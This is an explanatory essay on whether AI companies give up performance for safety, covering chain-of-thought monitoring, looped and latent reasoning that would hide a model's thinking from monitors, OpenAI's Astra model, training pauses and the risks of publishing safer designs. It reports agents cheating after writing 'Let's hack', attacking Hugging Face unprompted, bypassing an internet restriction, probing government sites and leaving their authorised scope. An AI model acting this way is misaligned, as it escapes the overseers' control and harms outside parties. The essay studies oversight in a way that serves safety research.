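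A better estimate would start from a list of attempts chosen without regard to their outcomes. AI Impacts has begun collecting cases in which people took early action against a new risk, such as the physicist Leó Szilárd's secret patent on the nuclear chain reaction, but good matches are hard to find. Stanford Law School's *On Asilomars* counted at least two cases, including the 1975 conference, in which scientists called for a pause in their own research until they could meet to discuss it. It also found several other contenders. Grace mentions an attempt to repeat the process for stem-cell research, which apparently failed because people disagreed about ethics rather than science, whereas disputes over AI agents involve both.

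## Whether AI developers have changed designs for safety

No funder is in the NIH's position to require safer designs, so it matters what AI companies have been willing to give up on their own. A company changes a design for safety if safety is its reason for rejecting a better-performing design or for keeping a safer one despite its drawbacks.

Suppose a company can build either a model whose reasoning people can read or one whose reasoning they can't. The readable model solves 74% of a set of test problems and the unreadable one solves 80%. If the company builds the readable model for safety, it gives up six percentage points of performance, which counts as changing the design for safety. If both models solve 80%, choosing the readable one is very weak evidence of such a change, because the company gives up no performance. If the company spends three months on extra checks and then sells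 the unreadable model anyway, it has only delayed that design's release.

AI companies have faced a real choice much like this one.

### Why models write down their reasoning

Most leading models in 2026 write out their reasoning, called a chain of thought, before they answer. Monitorability is how well an overseer can detect misbehaviour by reading this text. Models that cheat on a task have often first written something like "Let's hack", which a second program can catch before the model acts.

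*Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) explains why hard problems push models to write out their reasoning. Nearly all frontier models are transformers, which pass information upwards through a stack of layers and then produce a token, meaning a word or part of a word. A late layer's results can reach an early layer only if the model writes them down and reads them again.

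A model might be given a box of numbered cards, each naming the next card to look up, and asked where the trail leads after 1,000 cards. It has to read each card before it can look up the next. If the model has 100 layers and each can look up one card, which simplifies how real layers work, it can follow 100 cards before it has to write down where it is. It needs at least nine such notes to finish, and a monitor can read all of them.

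Korbak and colleagues call a model's need to write out its reasoning on hard problems the necessity to think out loud. On easier problems, a model may write out its reasoning only because it tends to, and training could remove that tendency. Even on hard problems, the written reasoning might leave out the incriminating part or give words private meanings. Korbak and colleagues think private meanings are unlikely by default, because models learn to write by imitating people. They are less sure that every serious harm requires a lot of reasoning.

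Other designs remove the need for notes. In latent reasoning, a model feeds its internal numbers back into its first layer instead of turning them into words. A looped transformer is a more limited version that runs data through some of its layers several times before writing the next token. Raschka, who writes about model architectures, cites Nanbeige, a small open model that uses the same 22 layers twice, so it works like a 44-layer model without storing twice as many numbers. If the 100-layer model in the card example could loop ten times, it could follow the whole trail without writing anything.

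Models that use latent reasoning aren't always harder to monitor than models that reason in writing. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes an experiment in which hints were added to maths problems and other questions, to test whether a monitor could detect when a model had relied on one. The result depended on the task and the monitor. But detecting the use of a hint is much easier than detecting a plan that an agent carries out over several hours.

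### What researchers asked for in 2025

The paper by Korbak and colleagues has about 40 authors, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, and other researchers at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Korbak and colleagues asked developers to build good tests of monitorability, publish the results with each model, and consider the scores when deciding what to train and release.

The paper's recommendations are mild. If a new architecture would make reasoning unreadable, developers "might consider whether to proceed" and record the decision if they release the model. If monitorability falls during training, they might go back to an earlier saved version. The paper also accepts that a developer might reasonably give up a little monitorability for a dramatic improvement in a model's behaviour. A company could therefore study an unreadable design, build it, document its reasons and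 still have followed the recommendations.

OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) describes 13 evaluations in 24 environments. Some change the model's situation and test whether a monitor can tell from the chain of thought why the model's behaviour changed. Others use problems with only a few possible solutions and test whether the monitor can tell which one the model used. A third group tests whether the monitor can predict something about the result, such as whether the model cheated.

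In almost every setting, reading the chain of thought worked much better than watching only actions and answers. Models that thought for longer were easier to monitor. OpenAI also followed two of its large reinforcement learning runs and found that monitorability rose early and then didn't change much. OpenAI acknowledges that two runs can't rule out a decline with much more training. Scores were very low on the test of whether people can see a model's reasoning about flattery.

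OpenAI also trained a family of models of different sizes and found that a company can use a smaller model that thinks for longer instead of a large one that thinks briefly. The smaller model can be nearly as capable and much easier to monitor, but it needs more computing power for each answer. OpenAI calls this a "monitorability tax", and it is the kind of cost the test is about. OpenAI wrote that it "may become necessary to pay such a tax", which suggests that it wasn't yet doing so routinely.

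OpenAI's policy of not training directly on the chain of thought comes closer to a real sacrifice. OpenAI describes the chain of thought as a private space where a model can think whatever it wants without punishment. Punishing bad reasoning might produce a better-behaved model, or might only teach the model to stop writing that reasoning down. By leaving the text alone, OpenAI gives up an easy way to make reasoning shorter, cheaper and more presentable. We don't know how large this sacrifice is, and it may be small, since free reasoning also helps models reach correct answers.

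In January 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, turned these ideas into recommended norms in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*. The brief recommends that developers prefer architectures that need written reasoning, "all else equal", until researchers have an equally good way to understand models' internal workings. Taken literally, this never requires developers to give anything up, because all else isn't equal once the safer design has a disadvantage. The brief goes further in one example, where a developer turns down a change that would make a model slightly more capable but much harder to read. It then adds that other considerations may override its recommendations.

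### Measuring how much a model can think unseen

A norm about architecture needs a way to tell whether a company has broken it. Engineers don't agree on what counts as a layer in a new design, so counting layers isn't enough. In the Google DeepMind paper *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth*, Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah (2026) propose measuring the longest chain of calculations a model can do without passing through something people can read.

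A model's depth is the number of steps its work takes when broken down into simple operations on one or two numbers. Operations that can happen at the same time count as one step. Adding eight numbers, for example, takes three steps, because the model can add four pairs at once, then two pairs, then the last pair. The smallest model analysed from Google's Gemma 3 family has a depth of at most 4,490, and the largest, with about 27 times as many parameters, has a depth of at most 11,662. Companies can therefore make ordinary models much bigger without letting them do much more unseen reasoning in a row.

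DiffusionGemma, another Google model, drafts many words at once and revises them over a series of steps. According to *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026), its depth is 28.6 times that of the corresponding ordinary model if people can't interpret what passes between the steps, but only 1.1 times if they can.

Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026), in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, try to make that judgement less arbitrary. Their paper, from the research organisation Redwood Research, counts a model's output as readable under three conditions. The model must have first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, nobody may have added new symbols without such a meaning, and nobody may have trained the model to use the text as a code for something else. For an ordinary transformer, they put the depth at roughly

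$$L \times (4\lceil \log_2 d \rceil + \lceil \log_2 S \rceil + 17)$$

where $L$ is the number of layers, $d$ is the model's width (how many numbers represent each token inside it), $S$ is the length of the text in tokens, and the brackets mean rounding up. Take an imaginary model with 100 layers, a width of 16,384 and a text of about a million tokens:

| Design | Approximate depth |
|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | 9,300 |
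| The same model, twice as wide | 9,700 |
| The same model, with every layer looped three times | 27,900 |
| The same model, with 1,000 latent steps in place of written ones | 9,300,000 |

No open model that reasons in text has a depth above 17,000, according to Sheffield and colleagues. A looped model's depth can be close to an ordinary model's or far greater, depending on how many loops its developer chooses. The depth of full latent reasoning is in an entirely different range.

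A developer can calculate this number before training the model, when the design is still easy to change. But the number doesn't reflect what happens in training, so a model whose chain of thought has turned into gibberish gets the same score as one that writes clear English. The measure also misses some changes in how models communicate. If several deeply looped models switch from sending each other text to sending internal numbers, their combined depth may barely change, even though people can no longer read their messages.

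### What happened with Astra

In September 2026 the technology publication *The Information* reported that OpenAI had built its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, with looped layers. OpenAI didn't deny it. *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?* (Hashim, 2026) quotes Pachocki's reply that the depth of Astra's computation was "within a factor of two of GPT-4". GPT-4 was built before models did much reasoning in writing, so a model at most twice as deep should still have to write down much of its reasoning on hard problems.

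OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reported that Astra was less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It isn't clear how much the loops contributed to this. Sheffield and colleagues consider it plausible that OpenAI's best earlier models were about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep. Even a doubling would equal years of ordinary growth in depth. Later that year, the business magazine Inc. Russia described an OpenAI study of models from GPT-5 to Astra that linked the loss of transparency to architecture, training methods and efforts to save computing power, as well as to greater ability. If that account is accurate, OpenAI accepted less readable reasoning partly to save money, which is the opposite of the behavior the test is meant to detect.

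OpenAI's researchers disagreed with the warning and said the company had limited the looping to keep Astra's reasoning legible, according to Kahn (2026) in *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI’s Astra model...*. Pachocki, a senior executive, added that OpenAI had worked to preserve chain-of-thought monitoring since its first reasoning models. His recollection is useful evidence because he would know, though he was defending a new product. He didn't name a design that OpenAI had turned down or say what it gave up by doing so.

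Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, said that if the report was true, the company seemed to be violating "one of the few redlines" in the industry. Daniel Kokotajlo, who used to work on governance at OpenAI, worried that other companies might go further even if OpenAI didn't. Both men were reacting to public reports, not recalling how OpenAI chose its designs, so their statements aren't evidence of why it chose this one. Adler's redline was also much weaker in writing, since the Frontier Model Forum had recommended only a preference. Kokotajlo's worry has some support from Mynet's *OpenAI'ın yeni yapay zekâ tekniği endişe yarattı*, a Turkish news report that relays the claim that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have also discussed the technique.

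A week after the launch, Redwood Research's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) suggested how companies could replace such statements with evidence. It has three parts:

- Companies would report the opaque serial depth of all their models near the frontier, including internal prototypes, and an outside body would verify the figures.
- They would regularly share what they know about their models' monitorability, and let outside experts check it and run their own experiments.
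- They would publish a policy on which architectures worry them, what evidence would reassure them, and how they trade performance against monitorability.

The proposal covers any internal model at least as capable as the best public model of six months earlier, because abandoning a design is cheaper before a company has built products on it. Outsiders might not need to see the architecture, since they could interview employees, who could also tell them in confidence if any figures were false. The third part, publishing trade-offs, would help most in determining whether developers have changed designs for safety, because a company would have to state what it gave up and why.

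### Safety or performance

Models still reason in words, perhaps because safety researchers persuaded companies to protect the practice, or perhaps because it worked.

Developers began having models reason in words because models could solve harder problems when they wrote down intermediate results. Astral Codex Ten's *The Specter Of Neuralese* calls the practice "purely a capabilities play" that happened to be very good for safety. The essay says companies didn't quickly move on to latent reasoning because a model can learn to reason in words from the huge amount of text in which people do so, while nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in a model's internal numbers. Academic research also supports this explanation. *How concerned should we be about Astra's recurrent architecture?*, an online essay, notes that researchers have studied looped transformers since 2023. The deepest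 of these models trained with up to 32 loops, compared with the three or four that the essay guesses Astra has, and the number of loops hasn't necessarily risen over the years.

On this account, developers kept readable reasoning for the same reason they kept transformers, and safety had little to do with it. Astra fits this account fairly well, because OpenAI used looping to get more from a smaller, cheaper model even though its chief scientist had signed the 2025 paper.

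The case for the first explanation depends on why OpenAI stopped at a few loops. If more loops would have made Astra much better or cheaper, OpenAI gave up a lot to keep its reasoning legible, and it met the test. If they would have added almost nothing, OpenAI gave up little. The available estimates disagree. Kahn cites studies in which looped transformers matched standard ones with 50% to 90% less computing power, which would mean that the limit was a large sacrifice. Astral Codex Ten asked an AI model, which estimated that doubling the number of layers by looping is worth about 0.03 of a model generation, compared with about 0.25 for adding real layers. Those figures are the model's guess, but the reasoning behind them is sensible. A real layer gives a model more room for knowledge, while a loop only lets it apply the same knowledge again. Each loop also uses computing power that the model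 could have used to write more.

Readable reasoning seems to have lasted until 2026 mostly because of performance, and concern for safety may be part of why Astra didn't move further away from it. OpenAI's own experiments would probably settle how much each reason mattered.

Developers also have practical reasons to want readable models. They use the chain of thought to find bugs in their tests and to notice when a model is cheating in training. In July 2026, OpenAI agents attacked the company Hugging Face on their own during an evaluation. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, a think tank, told Kahn that reading the agents' reasoning was one of the only ways to piece together what had happened. After such an incident, a company may keep reasoning readable because it needs the records. This would help safety, but only while the company values the records more than the performance it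 gives up.

### Pauses, a shelved release and a changed pledge

Several companies also held back their systems in 2026. These steps took time and money, so they are evidence that safety concerns can affect what a company does. Most of the steps changed a schedule.

After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI stopped one kind of reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks (Axios, *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, 2026). In September it paused training, testing and running its most capable models with tools. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) attributes this pause to an agent that bypassed a restriction on its internet access during training and contacted an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked the pause to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI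 said it would resume training only once it was confident in additional safeguards.

A language model without tools can only produce text, so the September pause briefly made OpenAI's most capable models work more like oracles. But OpenAI presented the pause as a temporary precaution. The models themselves stayed the same, so in the terms used for oracles, the pause was containment rather than a safer internal design.

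Later that month OpenAI shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which hadn't reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters's *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026). This comes closer to meeting the test, because OpenAI gave up sales of a newer model and left customers with the previous one. It resembles the suggestion by Korbak and colleagues that a developer might go back to an earlier version if monitorability falls. However, GPT-6 Astra is also an agent, so OpenAI was choosing between two versions of the same kind of system. If it fixes the newer one and releases it, the decision will have changed only the release date.

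Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a pause of several weeks in the company's higher-risk reinforcement learning environments, which are practice tasks used to train its models. This is the closest of these steps to a change in the system's design, since the tasks a model practises help determine what it learns. Dropping the riskiest tasks for good and accepting a less capable agent would have met the test. Because the pause was temporary, the model gets the same kind of practice later, unless Anthropic changed the tasks in the meantime.

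OpenAI has also accepted an ongoing expense for safety that doesn't delay anything. The company says that it monitors all of Astra's tool use for outside customers and that this takes a significant amount of computing power. But it had already decided to build the agent it monitors. Companies may accept this kind of safeguard more readily because it lets them keep the product their customers want.

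The pauses came only months after Anthropic weakened a promise to pause. In February 2026 it rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out the safeguards its models need, and dropped a pledge to stop development if those safeguards were inadequate. Under the new version, it wouldn't pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to what the race model of Armstrong and colleagues predicts, because a developer with no lead can't be very cautious without falling behind. The old pledge also concerned timing, so removing it didn't change a design, but it made Anthropic less likely to stop for long enough to develop a different one.

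These events suggest that pledges are a poor guide to when companies will pause. Anthropic paused some of its training six months after giving up its general promise to do so, and OpenAI paused after particular incidents. After an incident, a company has a specific problem to fix and can resume once it thinks it has fixed it. Nothing similar prompts it to act on a design that might be dangerous in some future model, which may be one reason companies have responded to incidents by waiting and adding safeguards rather than changing designs.

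The proposals that followed in late 2026 were also mostly about timing. TRT Haber's *Anthropic ve OpenAI, henüz yayımlamadıkları çok daha gelişmiş yapay zeka sistemlerine sahip*, which relays an Axios report based on unnamed sources, describes Anthropic and OpenAI as struggling to control unreleased models far more advanced than their public ones. The options under discussion reportedly included keeping the most advanced models in-house and halting the training of new ones. The first option would put both companies in the position of Alder, the imaginary company with no customers to reassure.

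In December, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed a law to slow the use of AI to build better AI. Patel (2026), in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models*, describes the proposal as a waiting period, initially of 60 to 90 days, before a company may use a newly trained model to help develop a more capable one. Patel would also require the company to release the model publicly for at least 90 days first, so that outsiders can find its faults. Either rule would give researchers more time with each generation of models, but developers could still make the next one an agent whose reasoning nobody can read.

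## Whether publishing a safer design helps misusers

People who invent safer AI designs rarely run a company that could build one at full scale, so they have to persuade someone who does. Publishing the design is an obvious first step, because developers won't spend billions of dollars on a method they can't inspect. Publication also makes the design available to criminals, terrorists and repressive governments.

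### How a design that works could still do harm

If a non-profit released an honest oracle that anyone could download, a terrorist could ask it a dangerous question and get an accurate answer. The guardrail in Bengio's Scientist AI design should withhold such answers, but it is ordinary code around the predictor, so someone with their own copy could leave it out. The predictor itself wouldn't refuse, because the rule that should keep it from acquiring goals also forbids penalising it for harmful answers. Scientist AI isn't the only design with this weakness, since people who have a copy of a current model can often undo its training to refuse.

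A misuser could also turn the oracle into an agent by adding a scaffold. Bengio and colleagues accept that their guarantees don't prevent this. An honest predictor might even be more useful to a criminal than today's models, since criminals also want truthful answers from an assistant with no goals of its own.

Publicity could do harm even if nobody releases a copy of the system. If newspapers report that a small non-profit has built a superb predictor, governments that had never considered one may decide to build their own.

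These are all information hazards, meaning risks that arise from spreading true information. Bostrom (2011), in *Information Hazards*, sorts them partly by what spreads:

- A data hazard comes from specific details, such as the genetic sequence of a deadly virus. The oracle's weights, the numbers that training produced, are details of this kind.
- An idea hazard comes from a general idea that a capable reader can develop alone, such as using nuclear fission to make a bomb. The oracle's training method might be enough for a large company.
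- An attention hazard comes from pointing people towards a powerful possibility, even one that is already public. Someone who wants to do harm has countless options to search through, and a news story can shorten the search.

Clumsy secrecy can also create an attention hazard, because an adversary who discovers that somebody is hiding an idea may conclude that it is valuable. Bostrom thinks the best response to an information hazard is often to carry on as if it didn't exist, since ignorance also has dangers. When a response is necessary, it can be as mild as investing less in the risky research. He also warns that secrecy has often served the people who keep the secrets.

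### Openness about safety and openness about capabilities

Bostrom returned to the subject in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development* (2017), arguing that a developer can be open about some things and closed about others, with different results.

When developers share their code and scientific results, they differ mainly in data and computing power, so the race becomes closer. A team that spends six months installing a safety mechanism, or accepts one that makes its system a hundred times slower, may lose first place to a less careful developer. The blogger Scott Alexander (2015) worries in *Should AI Be Open?* that if everything is public, the most careless person in the world determines the speed of AI research.

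Bostrom calls openness about safety techniques "unambiguously good, at least if it does not spill over too much" into other kinds of openness. A developer quickly finds out if a system is less capable than it hoped, but may get no warning that a system is less safe than it hoped. Outsiders can correct the developer's optimism about safety, and they may also care more about public safety than the developer's staff do. Openness about capabilities has mixed effects, because it helps governments prepare but may also worsen the race between developers.

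Spillover is a serious problem for a safer design because a new way to train a whole system might teach people a lot about building a stronger model, whereas a test that detects deception teaches them little. LawZero claims that the same training makes its predictor both accurate and safe. If that is right, a paper that explains how to make the predictor safe also explains how to make it accurate, and the performance that would persuade a company to use the design also makes it worth misusing. If the claim is wrong and the predictor performs poorly, misusers gain little from the paper, but leading companies won't adopt the design either.

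Publishing a design also makes different developers' systems more alike, so they may share the same flaw. If five companies copy one published predictor, a mistake in it might affect them all, whereas a single mistake probably wouldn't affect all five if each had invented its own way to make agents honest.

Bostrom thought openness would do less harm while advanced AI was still far away, because the information would have spread by the critical stage anyway. That argument is weaker in 2026 than it was in 2017. The main argument against closed research is political. Krakovna (2016) writes in *Clopen AI* that many people justifiably fear concentrating the power to create human-level AI, and that AI safety researchers disagree about how open the field should be.

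### When publication helps defenders more than attackers

When OpenAI announced its text-writing model GPT-2 in 2019, it withheld the larger versions for fear that people would use them to mass-produce fake news and reviews. Critics of that decision cited a rule from computer security, where researchers who find a flaw usually tell the software's maker first and the public soon afterwards. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) examines whether that rule applies to AI.

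"The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge" lists factors that affect whether publishing a discovery helps attackers or defenders. Publication helps attackers more if they wouldn't have got the knowledge anyway, can understand and apply it, and find everything they need in the publication. Those who gain most are in a "Goldilocks zone", capable enough to use a discovery but not to make it themselves. Publication helps defenders more if it tells them something new, if it leads many more people to work on a remedy, and if an effective remedy exists and can spread easily.

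The case for publishing is relatively strong for software flaws, because attackers can often find them independently, programmers can usually write a repair within weeks, and automatic updates deliver it to millions of computers. The case is weaker in other fields. In 2003 a researcher published a weakness in master-key systems for large buildings, and the only complete remedy was to replace the systems. The case is weaker still for nuclear research, since a centrifuge blueprint doesn't help anyone build better defenses, such as bunkers.

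Shevlane and Dafoe think AI is often more like locks than software, because its misuse exploits ordinary social habits. For example, criminals have used artificial speech to imitate a chief executive on the phone. People have good reasons to trust familiar voices, and a software update can't change that habit. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publishing AI research makes misuse worse in a significant fraction of cases, though they leave out the wider benefits of open science.

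Here is how their conditions might apply to a safer AI design:

| Condition | Theory alone | Theory, code and weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers would get it anyway | Some large states might | Few would, unless similar models are already public |
| Attackers can use it | Only with a great deal of money and skill | Many could |
| Defenders gain | Researchers can look for errors, and developers can try the method | They can also test the real system |
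| The benefit spreads cheaply | No, because each developer must train a new system | More cheaply, but companies must still replace their products |

Publishing the theory behind a safer design can help misusers among the companies and governments that have data centres but hadn't thought of the method. Publishing the model's weights as well extends that help to small groups. A non-profit should therefore be most careful with the weights if it worries about terrorists, and should be careful with the theory as well if it worries about a dictatorship.

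A published safeguard can also help attackers defeat it. "Defending Against Neural Fake News", which introduced Grover, a model built to generate fake news for research, found that once Grover's detector had removed the articles it recognised, the rest were harder to detect. An attacker with a private copy of a guardrail could similarly look for whatever it misses.

Researchers often defend publishing a result by saying that another group will soon publish it anyway. Shevlane and Dafoe would exclude this argument and ask which decision the researchers would want the whole field to make. That is a good way to choose a norm, but a researcher who follows the norm alone may achieve nothing.

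### Szilárd and the secret of fission

Nuclear physicists faced this problem in 1939. One of them, Leó Szilárd, had already thought of a nuclear chain reaction and, in 1934, taken out a secret British patent on it. Katja Grace studied his efforts for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), formerly the Singularity Institute. According to MIRI's *New report* (2015), which summarises her findings, it is unclear whether Szilárd meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, and it did neither.

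In January 1939 Szilárd, by then in New York, heard that scientists had split the uranium nucleus. If each split released more than one neutron, those neutrons could split further nuclei, and a bomb might be possible. Szilárd asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the work quiet, but Fermi replied "Nuts!", according to *Scientists with a secret*, Weart's reconstruction from letters and interviews.

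On February 2, Szilárd wrote to Frédéric Joliot, whose group in Paris was working on the same question. In *The Intellectual Migration*, Szilárd recalled writing that nothing should be published if fission turned out to release neutrons. Weart describes a much more tentative letter, which said that perhaps steps should be taken and that a telegram might follow. Two days later Fermi wrote to Joliot without mentioning secrecy. When no telegram came, the French published their finding that fission does release neutrons.

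The Columbia group had independently found the same thing. In March, Szilárd and Edward Teller persuaded Fermi to have *Physical Review* delay the group's papers. Fermi thought the French paper had left no secret to keep, but Szilárd pointed out that nobody had published how many neutrons each split released, the number that would determine whether a chain reaction could work.

Szilárd and his friends then tried to persuade scientists outside the dictatorships to delay publishing their results. Authors would still send papers to journals, which would record the date to protect scientists' credit for their discoveries but hold off printing. Laboratories in America, Britain, France and Denmark would exchange manuscripts privately. Two prominent British physicists agreed to support the plan, a group in Washington promised to withhold its future results, and Niels Bohr went along despite his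 doubts.

Joliot's group refused. They believed in open science, thought a bomb was many years away and doubted that private manuscripts would stay private. They also expected somebody else to break the agreement, and the group would then lose the credit and perhaps the money for its work on nuclear power. As far as they knew, the scheme came from two refugees with little standing at Columbia. Weart suggests they might have taken the proposal more seriously if Fermi or Bohr had written.

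In April the French published a paper with their estimate of the number of neutrons, and the agreement collapsed. According to MIRI's summary, the paper caused several world powers to start nuclear weapons programmes.

The physicists tried again once the war had begun, and by mid-1940 their self-censorship was fairly complete. They withheld some of the most useful results, including evidence that carbon could slow neutrons in a reactor and that reactors could make plutonium. German physicists tested graphite, a form of carbon, but because their samples were impure they wrongly concluded that it wouldn't work and turned to heavy water, which was scarce. A published American measurement might have made them look for the mistake. But Soviet physicists noticed that well-known American names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

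MIRI concludes that Szilárd's efforts probably slowed the German project in expectation, but that they may have made little difference because the project was far behind for other reasons. MIRI adds that nobody had separately checked these conclusions.

The second attempt was more successful partly because the war had made the danger obvious and partly because by then the physicists were hiding specific measurements. It was too late to hide the idea of a chain reaction, which an American press release had described in February 1939. In August 1945, days after the bombing of Nagasaki, the US government similarly published an official report that explained the general ideas behind the bomb but withheld details. According to the physicist Frank von Hippel, readers in other countries learned from the report but had to fill in the details themselves.

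Ord (2022) treats the history of the atomic bomb as a source of hints about AI, not a detailed guide. One important difference is that Szilárd wanted as few people as possible to use his results, whereas the inventor of a safer AI design needs the leading developers to use it, so complete secrecy would defeat the purpose. But Szilárd's plan to share manuscripts privately and record their dates could work for AI, since it would let chosen laboratories use a result while the researchers keep the credit.

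### What LawZero's board can control

LawZero published its theory in July 2026. Its safety argument does not cover deliberate misuse, which LawZero relies on governance to address. In January 2026, Bengio said that even a safe method could be misused "in the wrong hands for political reasons" (Goldman 2026, *AI ‘godfather’ Yoshua Bengio says he’s found a fix*). He expected difficult decisions about whom to work with, how to share the research and how to keep it from becoming "a tool of domination".

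LawZero had just appointed a board to help with those decisions. Maria Eitel, founder of the Nike Foundation, chairs it, and its members include Bengio, the historian Yuval Noah Harari and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace. Bengio said the board should help keep LawZero's mission grounded in democratic values and human rights.

LawZero's board can turn down a partner or keep a trained model private, but it can't take back a published paper. Any government can now try to build the predictor without the guardrail, though this would be hard from the paper alone because the paper has no finished method for labelling the training data. LawZero still controls most of what a misuser would need, mainly because much of it doesn't exist yet. The board's most important decisions will probably be about the labelling program, the labelled data and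 the weights.

LawZero may have less control over who gets its system if it trains one at the scale of the leading systems. That would cost far more than the $30 million it started with, and whoever pays may want a copy. If a government pays, the board might have to choose between giving that government a powerful predictor and not building one.

### The dispute over interpretability research

Researchers in interpretability, the study of how a model's internal numbers produce its behaviour, have also disagreed about publishing their work. It might let people check a model for hidden goals, but understanding how a model works can also help people build a stronger one.

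Published research on how language models work has helped others design new ones at least once. In 2022, researchers at Anthropic described induction heads, parts of a language model that find an earlier appearance of the current word and predict that whatever followed it then will follow it again. Later that year, researchers at Stanford and elsewhere used a test based on induction heads to find out what some alternatives to the transformer couldn't do. They then designed an alternative called H3 that could do it.

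In 2023 Nate Soares of MIRI supported interpretability research but argued that researchers should keep their work private if they come to understand AI well enough to advance its capabilities significantly. That understanding could help a company build a stronger model within months, while using it to make models safe might take years.

Supporters of publication answer that interpretability is a young field whose researchers need to check and extend one another's work. They also point out that keeping results inside a company doesn't stop that company from using them to build stronger models, and that most progress in capabilities has come from more computing power and trial and error, with little help from interpretability. Marius Hobbhahn and Lawrence Chan, also writing in 2023, found no general answer and recommended weighing how much each result would help safety against how much it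 would help capabilities. Researchers similarly disagree about whether training on human feedback sped up capabilities.

The evidence so far favours publishing most of this work. H3 shows that spillover happens, but nearly all frontier models are still transformers, so the effect on them seems small. Soares's warning concerns insights that would matter much more, and researchers could follow it by publishing now and stopping later. Stopping would be difficult, because someone who made such a discovery would have a lot to gain from publishing it, as Joliot did.

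### Full publication, staged sharing or secrecy

An example with invented numbers can show how the gain and the harm compare. Suppose the non-profit has three options for its oracle. It could publish everything, including the weights. It could share in stages, publishing the theory but giving the code and weights only to leading developers and outside testers. Or it could keep the whole design secret and try to persuade one company in private to use it.

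Let $a$ be the chance that leading developers adopt the design because of what the non-profit does, and $B$ the benefit if they do. Let $m$ be the number of extra misusers, meaning people who couldn't have done as much harm without the oracle, and $h$ the expected harm from each. The net value is

$$V = aB - mh$$

Let $B$ be 1,000 units, which already allows for the chance that the design isn't really safer or that developers soon drop it, and let $h$ be 1 unit:

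| Option | Chance of adoption | Extra misusers | Net value | Net value if adoption is ten times less likely | Net value if each misuser does ten times the harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full publication | 10% | 40 | 60 | −30 | −300 |
| Staged sharing | 8% | 5 | 75 | 3 | 30 |
| Secrecy | 1% | 1 | 9 | 0 | 0 |

Whether sharing the design is better than keeping it secret depends mostly on the chance that a leading developer will adopt it. Full publication breaks even at a 4% chance of adoption, and staged sharing at 0.5%. Companies have given up little performance for safety so far, so a 10% chance could easily be too optimistic. If the non-profit has good reason to think no leading developer will use the design, publishing the weights does harm for almost no gain.

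The choice between full publication and staged sharing depends more on the extra misusers. Compared with staged sharing, full publication raises the chance of adoption by two percentage points, a benefit of 20 units, but adds 35 misusers, who do 35 units of harm. Open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If misusers can download an equally capable model after four months, and the harm would have been spread evenly over two years, the oracle adds only a sixth of that harm. Full publication is then worth about 93 units and staged sharing about 79, so full publication becomes the better choice.

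The average harm per misuser is the hardest number to estimate, because it may come almost entirely from rare disasters. A one in 10,000 chance of doing 10,000 units of harm averages 1 unit, and nobody could measure such a small chance well enough to rule out one in 1,000. Staged sharing is the only option in the table that still has a positive value if either error occurs alone. If both occurred, every option would do net harm, and secrecy would do the least.

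Staged sharing has had mixed results in practice. After OpenAI withheld the larger versions of GPT-2, two master's students at Brown University built and released their own version within months. A frontier predictor would be much harder to copy because training one costs far more, though someone could still steal the weights. Staged sharing also requires somebody to decide whom to trust. The first recipients would be the companies and governments with the most computing power, which are also the most able to use an honest predictor as the tool of domination that Bengio fears.

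## Whether safety work counts for more when done early

Someone with an idea for a safer AI design can develop it now or wait until they know more about the systems it will have to replace. The case for starting now is that there may be an early window in which safety work changes the outcome more than the same work would later. By 2026 there was enough history to check some of this theory.

### Reasons to wait and reasons to start

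In *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014), Ord asked when people should do different kinds of work on risks that could end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects. His main reason to wait is nearsightedness, meaning that the further away a threat is, the harder it is to see what would help. A researcher might spend ten years making one kind of AI safe and then find that developers have built another kind, that regulation mattered more, or that mainstream researchers would have solved the problem anyway.

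He also gives reasons to start early:

- Course setting means working out which problem deserves the effort. The sooner people leave the wrong one, the less they waste.
- Self-improvement, such as training people or running an organisation better, pays off in every later year.
- Growth comes from investing money, or from recruiting people who then recruit others.
- Serial depth is the number of stages that have to follow one another. Builders can't start the tenth floor of a skyscraper before the ninth, however many of them there are.

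Ord is least certain about serial depth, because the business examples he knew of took a couple of years at most.

The benefit of early recruiting depends on how long the effort has to grow. Ord thought an hour of early recruiting could well produce a hundred hours of later work. If effort grows by 20% a year, one hour becomes $1.2^{25} \approx 95$ hours after 25 years, but only 2.5 hours after five.

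He roughly estimated that research on a specific risk might have less than a tenth as much value if done now as if done later, while work on growth or direction might have ten times as much. He therefore recommended spending the next decade mostly on growth and direction, and leaving most specialist research until later. He made an exception for early research that shows whether a risk is real or makes the subject academically respectable.

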